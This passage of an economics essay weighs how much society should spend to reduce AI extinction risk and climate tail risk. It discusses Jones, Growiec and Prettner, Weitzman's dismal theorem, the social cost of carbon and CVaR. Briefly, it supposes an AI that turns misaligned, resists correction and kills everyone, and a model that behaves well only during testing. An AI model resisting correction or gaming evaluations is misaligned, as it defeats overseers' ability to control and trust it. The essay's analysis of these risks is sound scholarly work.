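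A more modest version of the argument still holds. At $10 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3.3 quadrillion, so $100 billion of safety work pays for itself if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by 3 in 100,000. The August slides conclude that spending about that much, a third of 1% of GDP, is straightforward to justify. That depends on how much the first $100 billion would reduce the risk, and a curve fitted to a guess about spending a whole year's GDP is a poor guide to that. The cheapest and most useful safety research could easily reduce the risk several times more per dollar than the curve implies.

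In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones keeps to the larger claim that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce AI risk is justified in most scenarios. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) reports that Jones puts the minimum at 1% of GDP, more than $310 billion a year, and says the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The claim that spending should be far higher than it is now is easier to defend than the 1% minimum.

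### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

The spending model assumes that someone will build advanced AI. Jones (2023) earlier asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* whether society should use it at all, given that it might bring rapid growth but also extinction.

Suppose that running an AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. A year of life in the US is worth about $250,000, or six times yearly consumption per person. Another year of AI therefore brings an expected loss equal to 1% × 6 = 6% of yearly consumption and a gain of 10%, so society should keep running it. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption, and society should stop when the ratio reaches ten, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

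How soon that happens depends on relative risk aversion, θ. When θ is 1, the ratio rises so slowly that society should run the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times higher, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When θ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the cost is 12% from the start, and society should not switch the AI on at any value of θ that Jones tries.

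In a second version, society takes a single gamble. Either everyone dies at once, or growth rises permanently from 2% to 10%. Jones also considers a more extreme prize, immediate infinite consumption, and an AI that halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The highest chance of extinction worth accepting is:

| θ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
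|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When θ is above 1, there is an upper limit to the well-being that consumption can provide. People in rich countries are already fairly close to it, so even infinite consumption would add little. This limit doesn't apply to longer lives. Jones describes them as "in the same units" as extinction risk, since someone who avoids dying of cancer gains years of life, which is also what someone who dies in an AI catastrophe loses.

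Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI only raises consumption, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate falls, because a longer future is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90% in one of Jones's cases, because every later generation would live longer too. Jones notes that the model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and that many people would disagree.

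So a planner who maximises expected welfare may be cautious or extremely reckless, depending on two inputs that nobody knows well. Jones prefers a θ of 2 or more, partly because the results at 1 seem unappealing. But the economist Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, cites studies that suggest a lower value. They find that the value of a statistical life rises by between 0.5% and 1% when income rises by 1%. In Jones's framework that implies a θ of about 0.3 to 0.8, whereas a θ of 2 would make the value of life rise by more than 2%. At any θ of 1 or below, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. The studies cover today's range of incomes and may not apply to a society 55 times richer, but they make it harder to treat 2 as the obvious choice.

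### When a planner would refuse transformative AI

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a similar method but reach much more cautious conclusions. They consider transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people. If AI does not take over, consumption grows at 1.75% a year and AI poses no threat of extinction. If it does take over, growth rises to between 5% and 40%, but everyone dies immediately if the AI's goals conflict with human welfare.

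With growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, a planner whose θ is 1 would accept up to a 45% chance of extinction. The limit drops to 0.28% at a θ of 1.5 (the paper's text gives 0.0028%, but the 0.0028 in its table is a proportion) and to about 0.001% at a θ of 2. At a θ of 0.7, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction.

Growiec and Prettner also allow for an AI that starts out well aligned but later goes wrong, resists correction and kills everyone after 50 years. If θ is 2 and the chance of immediate disaster is 0.003%, the planner prefers no transformative AI at every growth rate and discount rate they try, however small the later danger. In a different set of cases, the planner refuses AI because the discount rate is low enough to give an ordinary future without AI infinite value, so no amount of growth can compensate for extinction at a known date.

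The limits at high θ are tiny largely because of one modelling choice. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of subsistence, and their tables imply that today's multiple is about 47,000. When θ is 2, well-being is 1 − 1/C, where C is that multiple, so humanity is already within 1/47,000 of the maximum and growth can add almost nothing. The same choice makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model, and nobody behaves as if the higher figure were true. Higher risk aversion does make the gamble less attractive, as they find, but their 0.001% figure deserves little weight.

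### The argument without future generations

Many of the people who worry most about extinction are longtermists, who care especially about how the distant future goes. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments shouldn't rely on the usual longtermist argument, which starts from the premise that the loss of all future generations would be overwhelmingly bad. Many people reject that premise, and the argument would also justify imposing extreme costs on people alive today for minuscule reductions in risk. Governments might have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, and voters would remove any government that tried.

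Ordinary cost-benefit analysis, they say, is enough. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and from published estimates for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI they derive a chance of about 1.85% over the next decade. That gives the average American roughly a 1% risk of dying in one, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. They then propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years, and work out its value on deliberately harsh assumptions:

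- The package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which saves 181,500 American lives on average.
- At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range at the time, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, a 7% discount rate reduces it to $646 billion.

About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive, and their share, $517 billion, exceeds the cost on its own. Shulman and Thornley think cutting the risk by 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that cut, a 3% discount rate and a value of $11.8 million per life, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. They add that a policy along these lines would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. Longtermists could still persuade people to pay for extras, such as refuges from which survivors could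 rebuild.

This argument avoids Jones's mistake about time and needs no model of well-being, but it does assume that the package cuts the risk of catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend that number by asking the reader to imagine many worlds like ours and agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and it may be for the package as a whole. On their harsh assumptions, the package breaks even at about 0.06 points, so there is little room for error unless some of the other assumptions are relaxed.

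The package is also mostly about disease, with some $300 billion of its roughly $320 billion in itemised costs going to biological threats and at most $10 billion to AI. The biological spending has independent support. By one estimate Covid cost the United States $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. Pandemics have happened often enough to give some idea of that chance, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes. The $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 1.5 in 100,000. Good safety research seems likely enough to do that, but this is a separate judgement, which the strong case for pandemic defence doesn't support.

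### Several catastrophes at once

The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in a 2015 paper, *Averting Catastrophes*, that a society facing several possible catastrophes can't judge each one separately. Even if averting any one of them is worth the cost, averting them all may not be.

Take some invented figures. Society would give up 20% of its consumption to avert any one of several similar disasters, and averting each would cost 15%. Every project passes by itself. In Martin and Pindyck's model, however, benefits add up while costs multiply, because each project takes its share from people whom the earlier projects have already made poorer. With θ at 2, averting n disasters is better than doing nothing if

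(1 + 0.25n) × 0.85^n > 1

where 0.25 comes from 1/(1 − 0.20) − 1. The left side is 1.06 for one disaster, 1.08 for two and 1.07 for three, and it falls below 1 at five. Society should avert two of them. If it approved every project that passed its own test, and there were five or more, it would end up worse off than if it had done nothing.

This matters when the projects are big. Several programmes on the scale of Jones's 15.8% would all draw heavily on the same income. Shulman and Thornley's package costs a little over 0.1% of GDP a year, so judging its parts separately does hardly any harm.

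### From a lecture hall to a rule

Andrew Leigh, an economist and a minister in the Australian government, drew on most of this work in a lecture at the University of Tasmania on 21 May 2026, which the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Leigh described survival as a missing market, because future people can't pay for their own protection and countries can leave the expense to each other. Companies earn more from making AI powerful than from making it safe. Leigh wanted governments to ask how any new technology affects the chance of extinction as well as growth, and thought it would be a mistake to abandon cost-benefit analysis just because the probabilities are so uncertain.

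In the lecture, Leigh gave "above 8 per cent of GDP" as the result of Jones's baseline calibration, but that figure is the average of the simulations. Leigh also linked the work to Weitzman's dismal theorem, while correctly noting that Jones's result doesn't depend on it. The lecture ends with broad priorities, such as prevention and international cooperation, and Leigh said that the aim was not to advocate a single policy.

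Critics of Jones have focused on this gap between wanting less risk and knowing how to get it. The economist Joshua Gans argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI progress dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. Gans also reports that another economist, Judy Chevalier, inferred a value of life of about $750,000 from what society spends on protection from asteroids. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk is worth $7,500 per person instead of $100,000. But asteroid budgets are weak evidence of what people want. Jones, Shulman and Thornley would say these budgets are an example of the neglect they criticize.

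Gans also doubts the danger itself. If a superintelligent AI would kill people only because they threatened its existence, and people have every reason to keep something so valuable running, then it has no motive to kill them. This answers one version of the threat, but not the simplest one in Growiec and Prettner's paper, where the AI has nothing against people and merely takes the energy and materials they need to use for other purposes.

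Lashkari accepts that the question is important and praises Jones for tackling it despite the lack of data, but thinks it is much less clear than it was with Covid what the money would buy. Lashkari also suspects that surveys of AI researchers overstate the risk, and asks whether society should plan for the worst probability within a plausible range instead of a single best guess. Another objection is that Jones treats how much to spend on safety and how intensively to use AI as separate choices. Most proposals for making AI safer also affect how fast it develops, so a regulator can't make one choice without the other. Jones hasn't really settled this. The August 2025 slides list a slowdown and a focus on narrow uses such as medical research as possible strategies, with question marks after them. In January 2026 Jones mentioned a tax on AI chips to fund safety research and international agreements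 like those on nuclear weapons.

The $3 billion testing rule shows why the objection matters. American lives are worth $3.3 quadrillion in total, so the rule covers its compliance cost if it lowers the chance of extinction by about one in a million. But a rule that raised the chance by one in a million, for instance by driving developers to a country with weaker standards, would do as much harm as the first would do good, and a regulator can't work out from the value of a life which effect a proposed rule would have.

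Delay could do much more harm than the $3 billion cost. Suppose AI would halve a yearly death rate of 1%. Each year without it then adds half a percentage point to everyone's risk of death, and each month adds about 0.04 points. If testing held such an AI back by one month, it would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about 0.04 points to save as many lives as the delay lost. That is over 400 times the one-in-a-million reduction that would justify the compliance bill. The true threshold is probably lower, since the medical gains would arrive gradually and many of the people who died in the meantime would be old. Still, a regulator who accepts standard valuation needs an estimate of the tests' duration at least as much as an estimate of their cost.

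## What climate economics learned about fat tails

Jones, Shulman and Thornley each assign a probability to disaster and a finite value to what it would destroy. Climate economists have argued at length about what happens to expected welfare when nobody can estimate either with confidence. Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, found that the standard calculation can then give an infinite answer. Other economists disputed this result, known as the dismal theorem, for several years after the paper appeared in a journal in February 2009.

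### The theorem, step by step

The model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Consumption today is set to 1, and future consumption, after climate damage, is an unknown amount C. Weitzman works with its logarithm, Y = ln C. Y is 0 if future people consume as much as people do now and −0.69 if they consume half as much, and it falls without limit as C approaches zero.

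The question is how much society should give up today to provide one more unit of consumption in the future, if that unit is certain to arrive. With the welfare function used earlier, an extra unit is worth C^(−θ) to people who consume C, where θ is relative risk aversion. The price of the sure unit is therefore

price = β × E[C^(−θ)] = β × E[e^(−θY)]

where β discounts the future. When θ is 2, a unit that reaches people living on a tenth of today's consumption counts 100 times as much as a unit today, so the bad futures have a large influence on the average.

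Suppose first that Y follows a bell curve with mean zero and a known standard deviation s, which measures how spread out the possible futures are. The average is then e^(θ²s²/2), or e^(2s²) when θ is 2. The price is finite for every s, but it climbs very fast:

| Spread s | Price of a sure future unit, before discounting |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 2,981 |
| 3 | 66 million |

In practice nobody knows s. Weitzman's analyst starts with a prior, which describes beliefs held before seeing any evidence. Its density is proportional to s^(−k) for some number k, a form statisticians often use when they want conclusions that don't depend on the units of measurement. The analyst then learns from n observations, which Weitzman loosely compares to n scientific studies. The observations make a large s unlikely but can't rule it out. After the update, the probability density falls off like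 s^(−(n+k)) for large s.

Averaging over the possible values of s turns the bell curve for Y into a Student's t distribution. The two look almost the same in the middle, but in the tails the density of Student's t falls off only like |Y|^(−(n+k)). This is a power law for the logarithm of consumption, which is a stronger condition than a power law for losses in money. Weitzman defines a fat tail more broadly, as any tail whose probabilities shrink more slowly than exponentially.

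The price is now an average of the right-hand column of the table, with weights that fall like s^(−(n+k)). The column grows like e^(2s²), which eventually outgrows any power of s, so the average is infinite. This holds for any finite n, however large, and for any θ that stays above zero as consumption shrinks. Weitzman gets the same result for a broad class of distributions, not just the bell curve.

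The infinity, however, comes from consumption levels near zero. Far out in the tail, as consumption C falls, its probability times the value of an extra unit keeps shrinking until C reaches about e^(−(n+k)/θ), and then grows. With θ at 2 and n + k at 10, that point is 0.7% of today's consumption. With n + k at 100, it is about 2 × 10^(−22), which at American levels is a hundredth of a quadrillionth of a dollar a year, too little to keep anyone alive.

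### A value for civilisation's survival

Weitzman therefore closes the model with a floor, D. Below it everyone is dead and welfare is zero. The height of the floor comes from the way people trade consumption against the risk of death. Let λ be the rate of that trade, so that a person would accept a small probability q of dying in return for extra consumption of q × λ. With θ at 2, the welfare of someone who consumes C is 1/D − 1/C. At today's consumption of 1 this equals 1/D − 1, and an extra unit is worth 1. A probability q of losing everything therefore costs q × (1/D − 1), which gives

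λ = 1/D − 1, or D = 1/(1 + λ)

Weitzman puts the value of a statistical life at very roughly 100 times a person's consumption, which implies a consumption floor, D, of about 1% of today's level. The value of civilisation, or of life on earth, is presumably much higher. If the multiple, λ, is 1,000, the floor falls to 0.1%.

The answer then depends heavily on λ. Weitzman gives the example of a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. At a λ of 1,000, society would give up 83% of its consumption to avoid it. The general formula when θ is 2 is pλ/(1 + pλ), where p is the probability of the catastrophe:

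| Survival value λ | Share of consumption worth giving up to avoid a 0.5% risk |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

These shares make most sense as a single payment out of one year's income, because the value of a life is usually a multiple of one year's consumption. The example also has only one disaster with a known probability, not a fat tail. Its result depends on p × λ, the product of risk and value of life that also appears in Jones's model.

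With a fat tail, the price of a guaranteed unit of future consumption depends on both λ and the amount of evidence. Enough observations will bring the price as close as one likes to its true value for a given λ, but with a fixed amount of evidence, the price rises without limit as λ increases. Weitzman concludes that analysts can't cut off the tail at a convenient point and be confident that the rest doesn't matter.

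Climate economists were doing more or less that. They relied on integrated assessment models, which are computer models that link economic growth to warming and its costs. To represent losses from warming, most of these multiplied consumption by a factor such as 1/(1 + bT²), where T is warming and b is a constant chosen to fit small amounts of warming. Weitzman pointed out that the factor e^(−bT²) fits just as well. If both give a loss of 2.5% at 2.5°C, they give losses of 9.3% and 9.6% at 5°C. At 30°C the losses are 79% and 97%, and with θ at 2 an extra unit of consumption is worth over 60 times as much under the second formula. No data could settle which formula is right. Running a model thousands of times with random inputs doesn't solve the problem, because few runs reach the extremes and modellers often truncate the inputs.

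### The climate figures, then and now

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Weitzman examined the 22 climate sensitivity studies behind the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). For each study, he took the level of warming that had a 5% chance of being exceeded, and these levels averaged 7°C. From the same studies, he judged the chance of more than 10°C to be about 1%.

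Weitzman then added feedbacks that the studies left out, such as methane from thawing permafrost. A simple formula for sensitivity is

S = 1.2 / (1 − f)

where 1.2°C is the warming without feedbacks and f is their strength. A sensitivity of 7°C corresponds to an f of about 0.83. Adding 0.067 for the missing feedbacks raises S to 11.5°C, and the same small addition turns 10°C into 22.6°C. Weitzman rounded the results to a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, over about two centuries, and said that they were "most definitely not based on hard science".

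Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected to averaging the upper limits of separate studies. If one study has 10 measurements and another has 10,000, the average of their upper limits is far too high, because pooling the data would give a range almost as narrow as the larger study's. Nordhaus also saw no empirical basis for the way Weitzman roughly doubled the figures to allow for extra feedbacks.

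The range has since narrowed. In 2007 the IPCC thought a sensitivity of 2 to 4.5°C likely and could not exclude much higher values. Its 2021 report gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. The best estimate stayed at 3°C. The new range leaves roughly a 5% chance of exceeding 5°C, while Weitzman gave about the same chance of exceeding 7°C. The IPCC's definition of sensitivity still excludes the release of carbon from permafrost, so the new range doesn't directly replace Weitzman's figures of 10°C and 20°C, but it makes them look much too high.

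### An infinite price and finite spending

Horowitz and Lange (2014), in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty*, showed that even where Weitzman's infinite price for the first unit applies, the best amount to spend on protection is finite, so society shouldn't spend everything on it. The economist Larry Karp made a similar argument in 2009, and Millner (2013) generalised the argument in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*.

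Suppose that future consumption has a 99% chance of equaling today's and a 1% chance of being zero, with θ at 2 and no discounting. The first unit sent to the future has infinite expected value, because it may go to people who have nothing. Once society has sent some, everyone in the future will have something, so the next unit has finite value. The best amount to send is 13% of today's consumption, or 6% if the chance of disaster is 0.1%.

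Discounting at 1% a year over a century lowers the 13% to 7%, about the same effect as making the disaster ten times less likely. Weitzman had suggested that uncertainty about the tail could matter more than the discount rate, which climate economists were then fiercely debating. But Millner reports that Karp found the best transfer about equally sensitive to both.

Nordhaus similarly complained that Weitzman's model contains no policy. The choice between policies depends on how much each one changes the tail. Even if the expected loss from asteroids were infinite, it would have no bearing on that choice if no policy could stop the worst impacts.

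Millner replies that Karp's argument assumes society can transfer consumption to the future with certainty. No climate policy does that, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries and a catastrophe remains conceivable even after deep cuts in emissions. Horowitz and Lange themselves say that, for investments in general, an analyst has to consider how returns vary across possible futures. An investment that returns nothing in the worst future gives no protection there.

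### Millner's condition

To bring policy into the theorem, Millner lets it change the probabilities of different amounts of warming. For large T, suppose that the probability density of warming falls off like T^(−g) and that damage makes consumption fall like T^(−d). If θ is above 1, the loss of welfare at T grows like T^(d(θ−1)). Multiplying by the density gives T^(d(θ−1)−g), and the total over all temperatures is finite only if that power is below −1. So expected welfare is finite only if

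g > 1 + d(θ − 1)

(The exponent a used earlier described the chance of exceeding a given level. The exponent of the density is one higher, so g = a + 1.)

In a standard model of climate feedbacks, doubling atmospheric CO2 eventually warms the planet by S = 1.2/(1 − f) degrees Celsius, where f is the strength of the feedbacks. S rises steeply as f approaches 1, so bell-curve uncertainty about f gives S a fat tail. In that tail, the probability density of S falls as 1/S^g, with g = 2. Nordhaus's model of the climate and economy has damages that grow with warming to the power d = 2, so expected welfare is finite only if θ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is below 1.5. Weitzman later estimated a much steeper damage function, with d at about 6.7, which lowers the limit to about 1.15. At the θ of 2 that Jones prefers, expected welfare is finite only if g is above 3 with Nordhaus's damages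 or above 7.7 with Weitzman's.

If a stricter policy makes the tail thinner, society should choose a policy at least strict enough to satisfy the condition. On Millner's figures with Nordhaus's damages, if θ is above 1.5, this requires keeping carbon dioxide below twice its pre-industrial level. If g is 2 under every policy, expected welfare is infinitely bad whatever society does. Millner notes that, under one natural way of ranking the policies, the best would then be to spend everything on cutting emissions, which nobody would accept.

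One objection to using g = 2 is physical. Climate sensitivity describes eventual warming, and the climate takes longer to reach that level when sensitivity is higher. In a simple model that Millner gives, warming by any particular date has an upper limit even if sensitivity has none. If the limit at some date is 5°C, a sensitivity of 3°C produces 2.4°C of warming by then, 10°C produces 3.9°C, and 20°C produces 4.4°C. The fat tail appears only in the infinitely distant future, which discounting makes irrelevant.

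Millner accepts that this may rule out a fat tail for temperature but not for consumption. In the usual damage formulas, some consumption survives at any temperature, even one at which blood would boil. If consumption reaches zero at some finite temperature, any chance of reaching that temperature makes expected welfare infinitely negative when θ is 1 or more. This is a fair criticism of the damage formulas, but the infinite result no longer requires a fat tail, because the loss at zero consumption is itself infinite.

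### How special are the assumptions?

Nordhaus first argued in 2009 that the dismal theorem holds only under limited conditions, and the 2010 paper compares cases in which the tail affects the result with cases in which it determines the result. A building code, for example, might set the minimum distance from a fault by planning for the worst earthquake in 100 years. Officials could redo the analysis for the worst in 1,000 years, then 10,000, and so on. The recommended distance would usually change for a while and then settle, but under the dismal theorem it would keep growing and never settle.

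To see which case fits large economic collapses, Nordhaus looked at falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The chance of a fall shrank with its size roughly as a power law, with an exponent of 4.2 for falls of more than 15% and 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. He concluded that with an exponent of 3, the theorem would apply only if relative risk aversion were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

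The threshold should be lower. These exponents describe the chance that output falls below a given level, and for such a power law the price becomes infinite once θ reaches the exponent. An exponent of 3 therefore requires a θ of only 3, and an exponent of 2.4 requires a θ of 2.4, which isn't far above the usual value of 2. The estimate for the largest collapses is also very imprecise. Nordhaus's data do suggest that ordinary wars and depressions fall short of the dismal case, but by a smaller margin. A country in those crises could also usually trade with others or receive aid from them, which it could not count on in a worldwide collapse.

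Nordhaus also used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice records to argue that climate sensitivity is very unlikely to exceed about 12°C. Such knowledge is hard to fit into Weitzman's model, where the analyst starts with almost no prior information, but scientists know a good deal of physics before they see any particular dataset.

Millner questions the prior more directly. Another standard method of representing ignorance gives a prior for s that falls off exponentially. The distribution of Y then has a thin tail by Millner's definition, under which a fat tail must follow a power law. But the infinity in the bell-curve case remains, because e^(2s²) also outgrows an exponential. The prior would have to fall off even faster to remove it. Millner's better point is that nobody has explained why climate sensitivity should determine the spread of future consumption.

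In *Cheering Up the Dismal Theorem*, McKitrick argues that the infinity arises because the logarithm poorly approximates the percentage change in consumption. But Weitzman defines growth as ln C, so there is no approximation to correct. McKitrick gets finite answers mainly by assuming that losses are spread evenly up to a fixed maximum. Under that assumption, a guaranteed unit of future consumption is worth 0.13 units today if the maximum loss is 95%, but 6.7 units if it is 99.9%. The result therefore depends on where the analyst sets the maximum, as Weitzman had warned.

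### The shape of the welfare function

A more promising solution is to deny that any loss is infinitely bad. Nordhaus imagines an asteroid that society could deflect for $10 trillion. If welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, society should pay even if the chance of a collision is 10^(−1,000,000). Since no society would do so, the welfare formula must be wrong for consumption near zero. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1974 that if welfare has a lower limit, and each extra dollar adds less welfare than the one before, expected welfare is finite for every gamble with a finite average payoff.

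Millner proposes a smooth function with this property, which adds a constant ν to consumption inside the usual formula:

u(c) = ζ × (ν + c/θ)^(1−θ)

Here ζ only sets the scale and sign. Relative risk aversion is close to θ at high consumption, but it falls to zero as consumption falls to zero. With a fat-tailed distribution and θ at 4, the price of a certain future unit of consumption falls by a factor of about 100 million as ν rises from 0.001 to 1, and changes little as ν rises further. Millner suggests setting ν above 1 because its exact value then hardly matters.

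The stable answers come from assuming that ruin isn't very bad, so they don't show that the fear of ruin can be ignored. With ν at 1 and θ at 4, an extra dollar is worth only 2.4 times as much to someone with nothing as to someone with today's average consumption. Most people would surely put the ratio far higher. With ν at 0.001, it is about 4 billion.

Weitzman objects that all such limits replace infinity with a large number whose size depends on an arbitrary choice. Millner replies that choosing between policies is easier than measuring welfare. When welfare has limits, changing outcomes only in cases of sufficiently small probability doesn't reverse a preference for one policy over another. This is true, but "sufficiently small" depends on how low the limit is, so society must still decide how bad the worst outcome is. Weitzman's model with the floor has a lower limit to welfare, and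 in it a 0.5% chance of extinction can still justify a payment of 83%.

Asking individuals doesn't necessarily settle whether society's total welfare has a lower limit. Millner gives an example in which each person's welfare has a lower limit but the total does not, because people differ in their aversion to risk and a tiny minority are extremely averse. With one set of parameter values, the total is infinitely negative whenever consumption falls below 27% of today's level. The example assumes that there is no upper limit to how risk averse people can be, which is hard to believe. Millner also notes that the usual models track consumption per person and ignore the number of people, though a disaster that drove consumption to zero would kill most of the population.

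### The social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the estimated damage, in dollars, from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), US agencies have used such estimates in their analyses since 2008. These estimates are the main official attempt to price a risk with a disputed tail.

A federal working group set the first government-wide values in 2010 by running three integrated assessment models with random inputs. It used the fat-tailed distribution for climate sensitivity described above, cut off at 10°C. Its main figures were averages at different discount rates, and it added the 95th percentile at a 3% rate to represent worse outcomes. In its 2021 update, the average at that rate was $51 a ton for emissions in 2020, and the 95th percentile was $152.

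Agencies that used these numbers were therefore considering bad outcomes, but they never faced the problem Weitzman raised. The cutoff removed the most extreme temperatures, and a 95th percentile does not depend on how bad the worst 5% of cases are. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) raised the central figure to $190, using newer models and a 2% discount rate, and acknowledged that its models still left out many kinds of damage.

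The federal government has since stopped using the estimates almost entirely. President Trump's Executive Order 14154, signed on January 20, 2025, disbanded the working group and criticised the calculation for "logical deficiencies" and "a poor basis in empirical science" (quoted by the White House environmental council, CEQ, 2025). The White House's *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154 Entitled Unleashing American Energy* (2025) says that the government will no longer maintain a uniform estimate. Agencies may put a dollar value on climate damage only where a statute plainly requires it (Chemnick, *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*, 2025). The White House expected such cases to be "few to none" (Argus Media, *White House ends use of carbon cost*, 2025).

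The EPA followed this approach in June 2025, when it proposed to repeal carbon limits for power plants without pricing the extra climate damage. On February 12, 2026, President Trump revoked the 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger health, the basis for most federal climate rules. Tandon, Keating and colleagues (2026), in *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?*, expected several legal challenges. The repeal also ended vehicle emission standards. E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* describes an EPA analysis in which the resulting costs exceed the $1.3 trillion in claimed savings.

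Both Weitzman and the administration thought the existing estimates looked more precise than they were. Weitzman wanted analysts to study the tail more closely and tell policymakers how little they knew. The administration removed the number, which has the same effect on a total of costs and benefits as setting it to zero.

### What carries over to AI

Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" with asteroids, pandemics and a few other potential catastrophes, and conceded that each might deserve its own fat-tailed analysis. His intuition in 2008 was that none was nearly as critical as climate change. Nordhaus mentioned "robotic enslavement" as one of the more exotic reasons to pay attention to tails. Neither developed the comparison between AI and climate change, so the rest of it is inferred from their models.

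Uncertainty about the spread of outcomes is a problem for AI as well as the climate, and it is worse for AI. Weitzman thought his theorem mattered less for asteroids than for the climate because astronomers know much about orbits and past collisions, so n + k is high. For a catastrophe caused by advanced AI, n, the number of observations, is zero. Surveys of experts don't raise it, because they record beliefs rather than outcomes. With no observations, the posterior is just the prior that the analyst assumed. A large expected loss may therefore reflect little more than the choice of prior, though this is no reason to treat the risk as zero.

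Like climate economists, analysts of AI risk need to put a value on survival. Jones's model already does, so it can't produce an infinite loss. For extinction, the main unknown is a single probability. The shape of the tail matters more for disasters that leave survivors, because the analyst then has to weigh a thousand deaths against a million or a billion.

Climate economists could use physics to argue about the tail. They had a formula for feedbacks, ice records that suggested an upper limit, and a model of how slowly the oceans warm. Nobody has an equation that links an AI system's abilities to the damage it might do, so the g and d in Millner's condition have no measured counterparts for AI. There is also no known physical law that guarantees decades of warning. The exponent of about 0.2 that one can extract from forecasters' answers only summarizes their opinions.

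AI's possible benefits are also much larger than those of carbon emissions. Cutting emissions means giving up cheap energy, but slowing AI might delay medical advances and leave the world less able to deal with other catastrophes, such as pandemics. If a future without advanced AI also has a fat tail, Weitzman's model with no cap on losses gives both options an infinite expected loss, so it can't rank them. Weitzman saw the same difficulty within climate policy, and asked how to compare the tail of warming with the tails of nuclear power and geoengineering.

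Following Weitzman's critics, an analysis of the testing rule should ask what the tests would change in the worst cases. Tests might catch models that give dangerous biological advice but miss a model that behaves well only during testing. If the worst disasters would come from the second kind, the rule would not shrink the far tail, so the size of that tail is not a reason to adopt it. Supporters would then have to justify the $3 billion by the smaller disasters that the tests could prevent.

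## Measures that look only at the worst cases: CVaR and limits on loss

Value at Risk (VaR) is the loss that society has a stated chance, such as 95%, of not exceeding. The 95th-percentile carbon price that US agencies once reported beside the average was a form of VaR. CVaR is the average loss in the tail that begins at VaR. At level b, it covers the worst 1 − b of cases, so a b of 95% means the worst 5%. Finance texts also call CVaR expected shortfall, tail VaR or average VaR.

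In the testing rule example, there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss without the rule. The 95% CVaR is then $200 billion, as given earlier, but the 95% VaR is zero because 99.9% of cases bring no loss. The rule lowers CVaR to $103 billion, including its own $3 billion cost. It raises VaR from zero to $3 billion, so a regulator who relied on VaR would count the rule's full cost but none of its benefit.

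### A formula for the tail average

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way to calculate CVaR without working out VaR beforehand:

CVaR at level b = the minimum over t of t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / (1 − b)

Here L is the loss and t can be any number. One can think of t as a reserve set aside in advance. Each dollar of reserve costs a dollar, and each dollar by which the loss exceeds the reserve costs 1/(1 − b) dollars, which is $20 when b is 95%. Adding a dollar to the reserve therefore saves, on average, $20 times the probability that the loss exceeds the reserve, which is worth doing as long as that probability is above 5%. The best t is the lowest amount that losses exceed no more than 5% of the time, which is VaR, and the average total cost at that t is CVaR. For the testing rule's disaster, the best t is zero, and the formula gives $10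 billion / 0.05 = $200 billion, as before.

An analyst can search over policies and t together, and with a finite list of scenarios the problem is often a linear program, which computers solve quickly. Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed that losses vary continuously, but losses from catastrophes often jump between separate values, which makes "average loss beyond VaR" ambiguous. For the testing rule, it could mean $10 billion or $10 trillion, depending on whether the average includes cases where the loss exactly equals VaR. A later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the theory to such losses.

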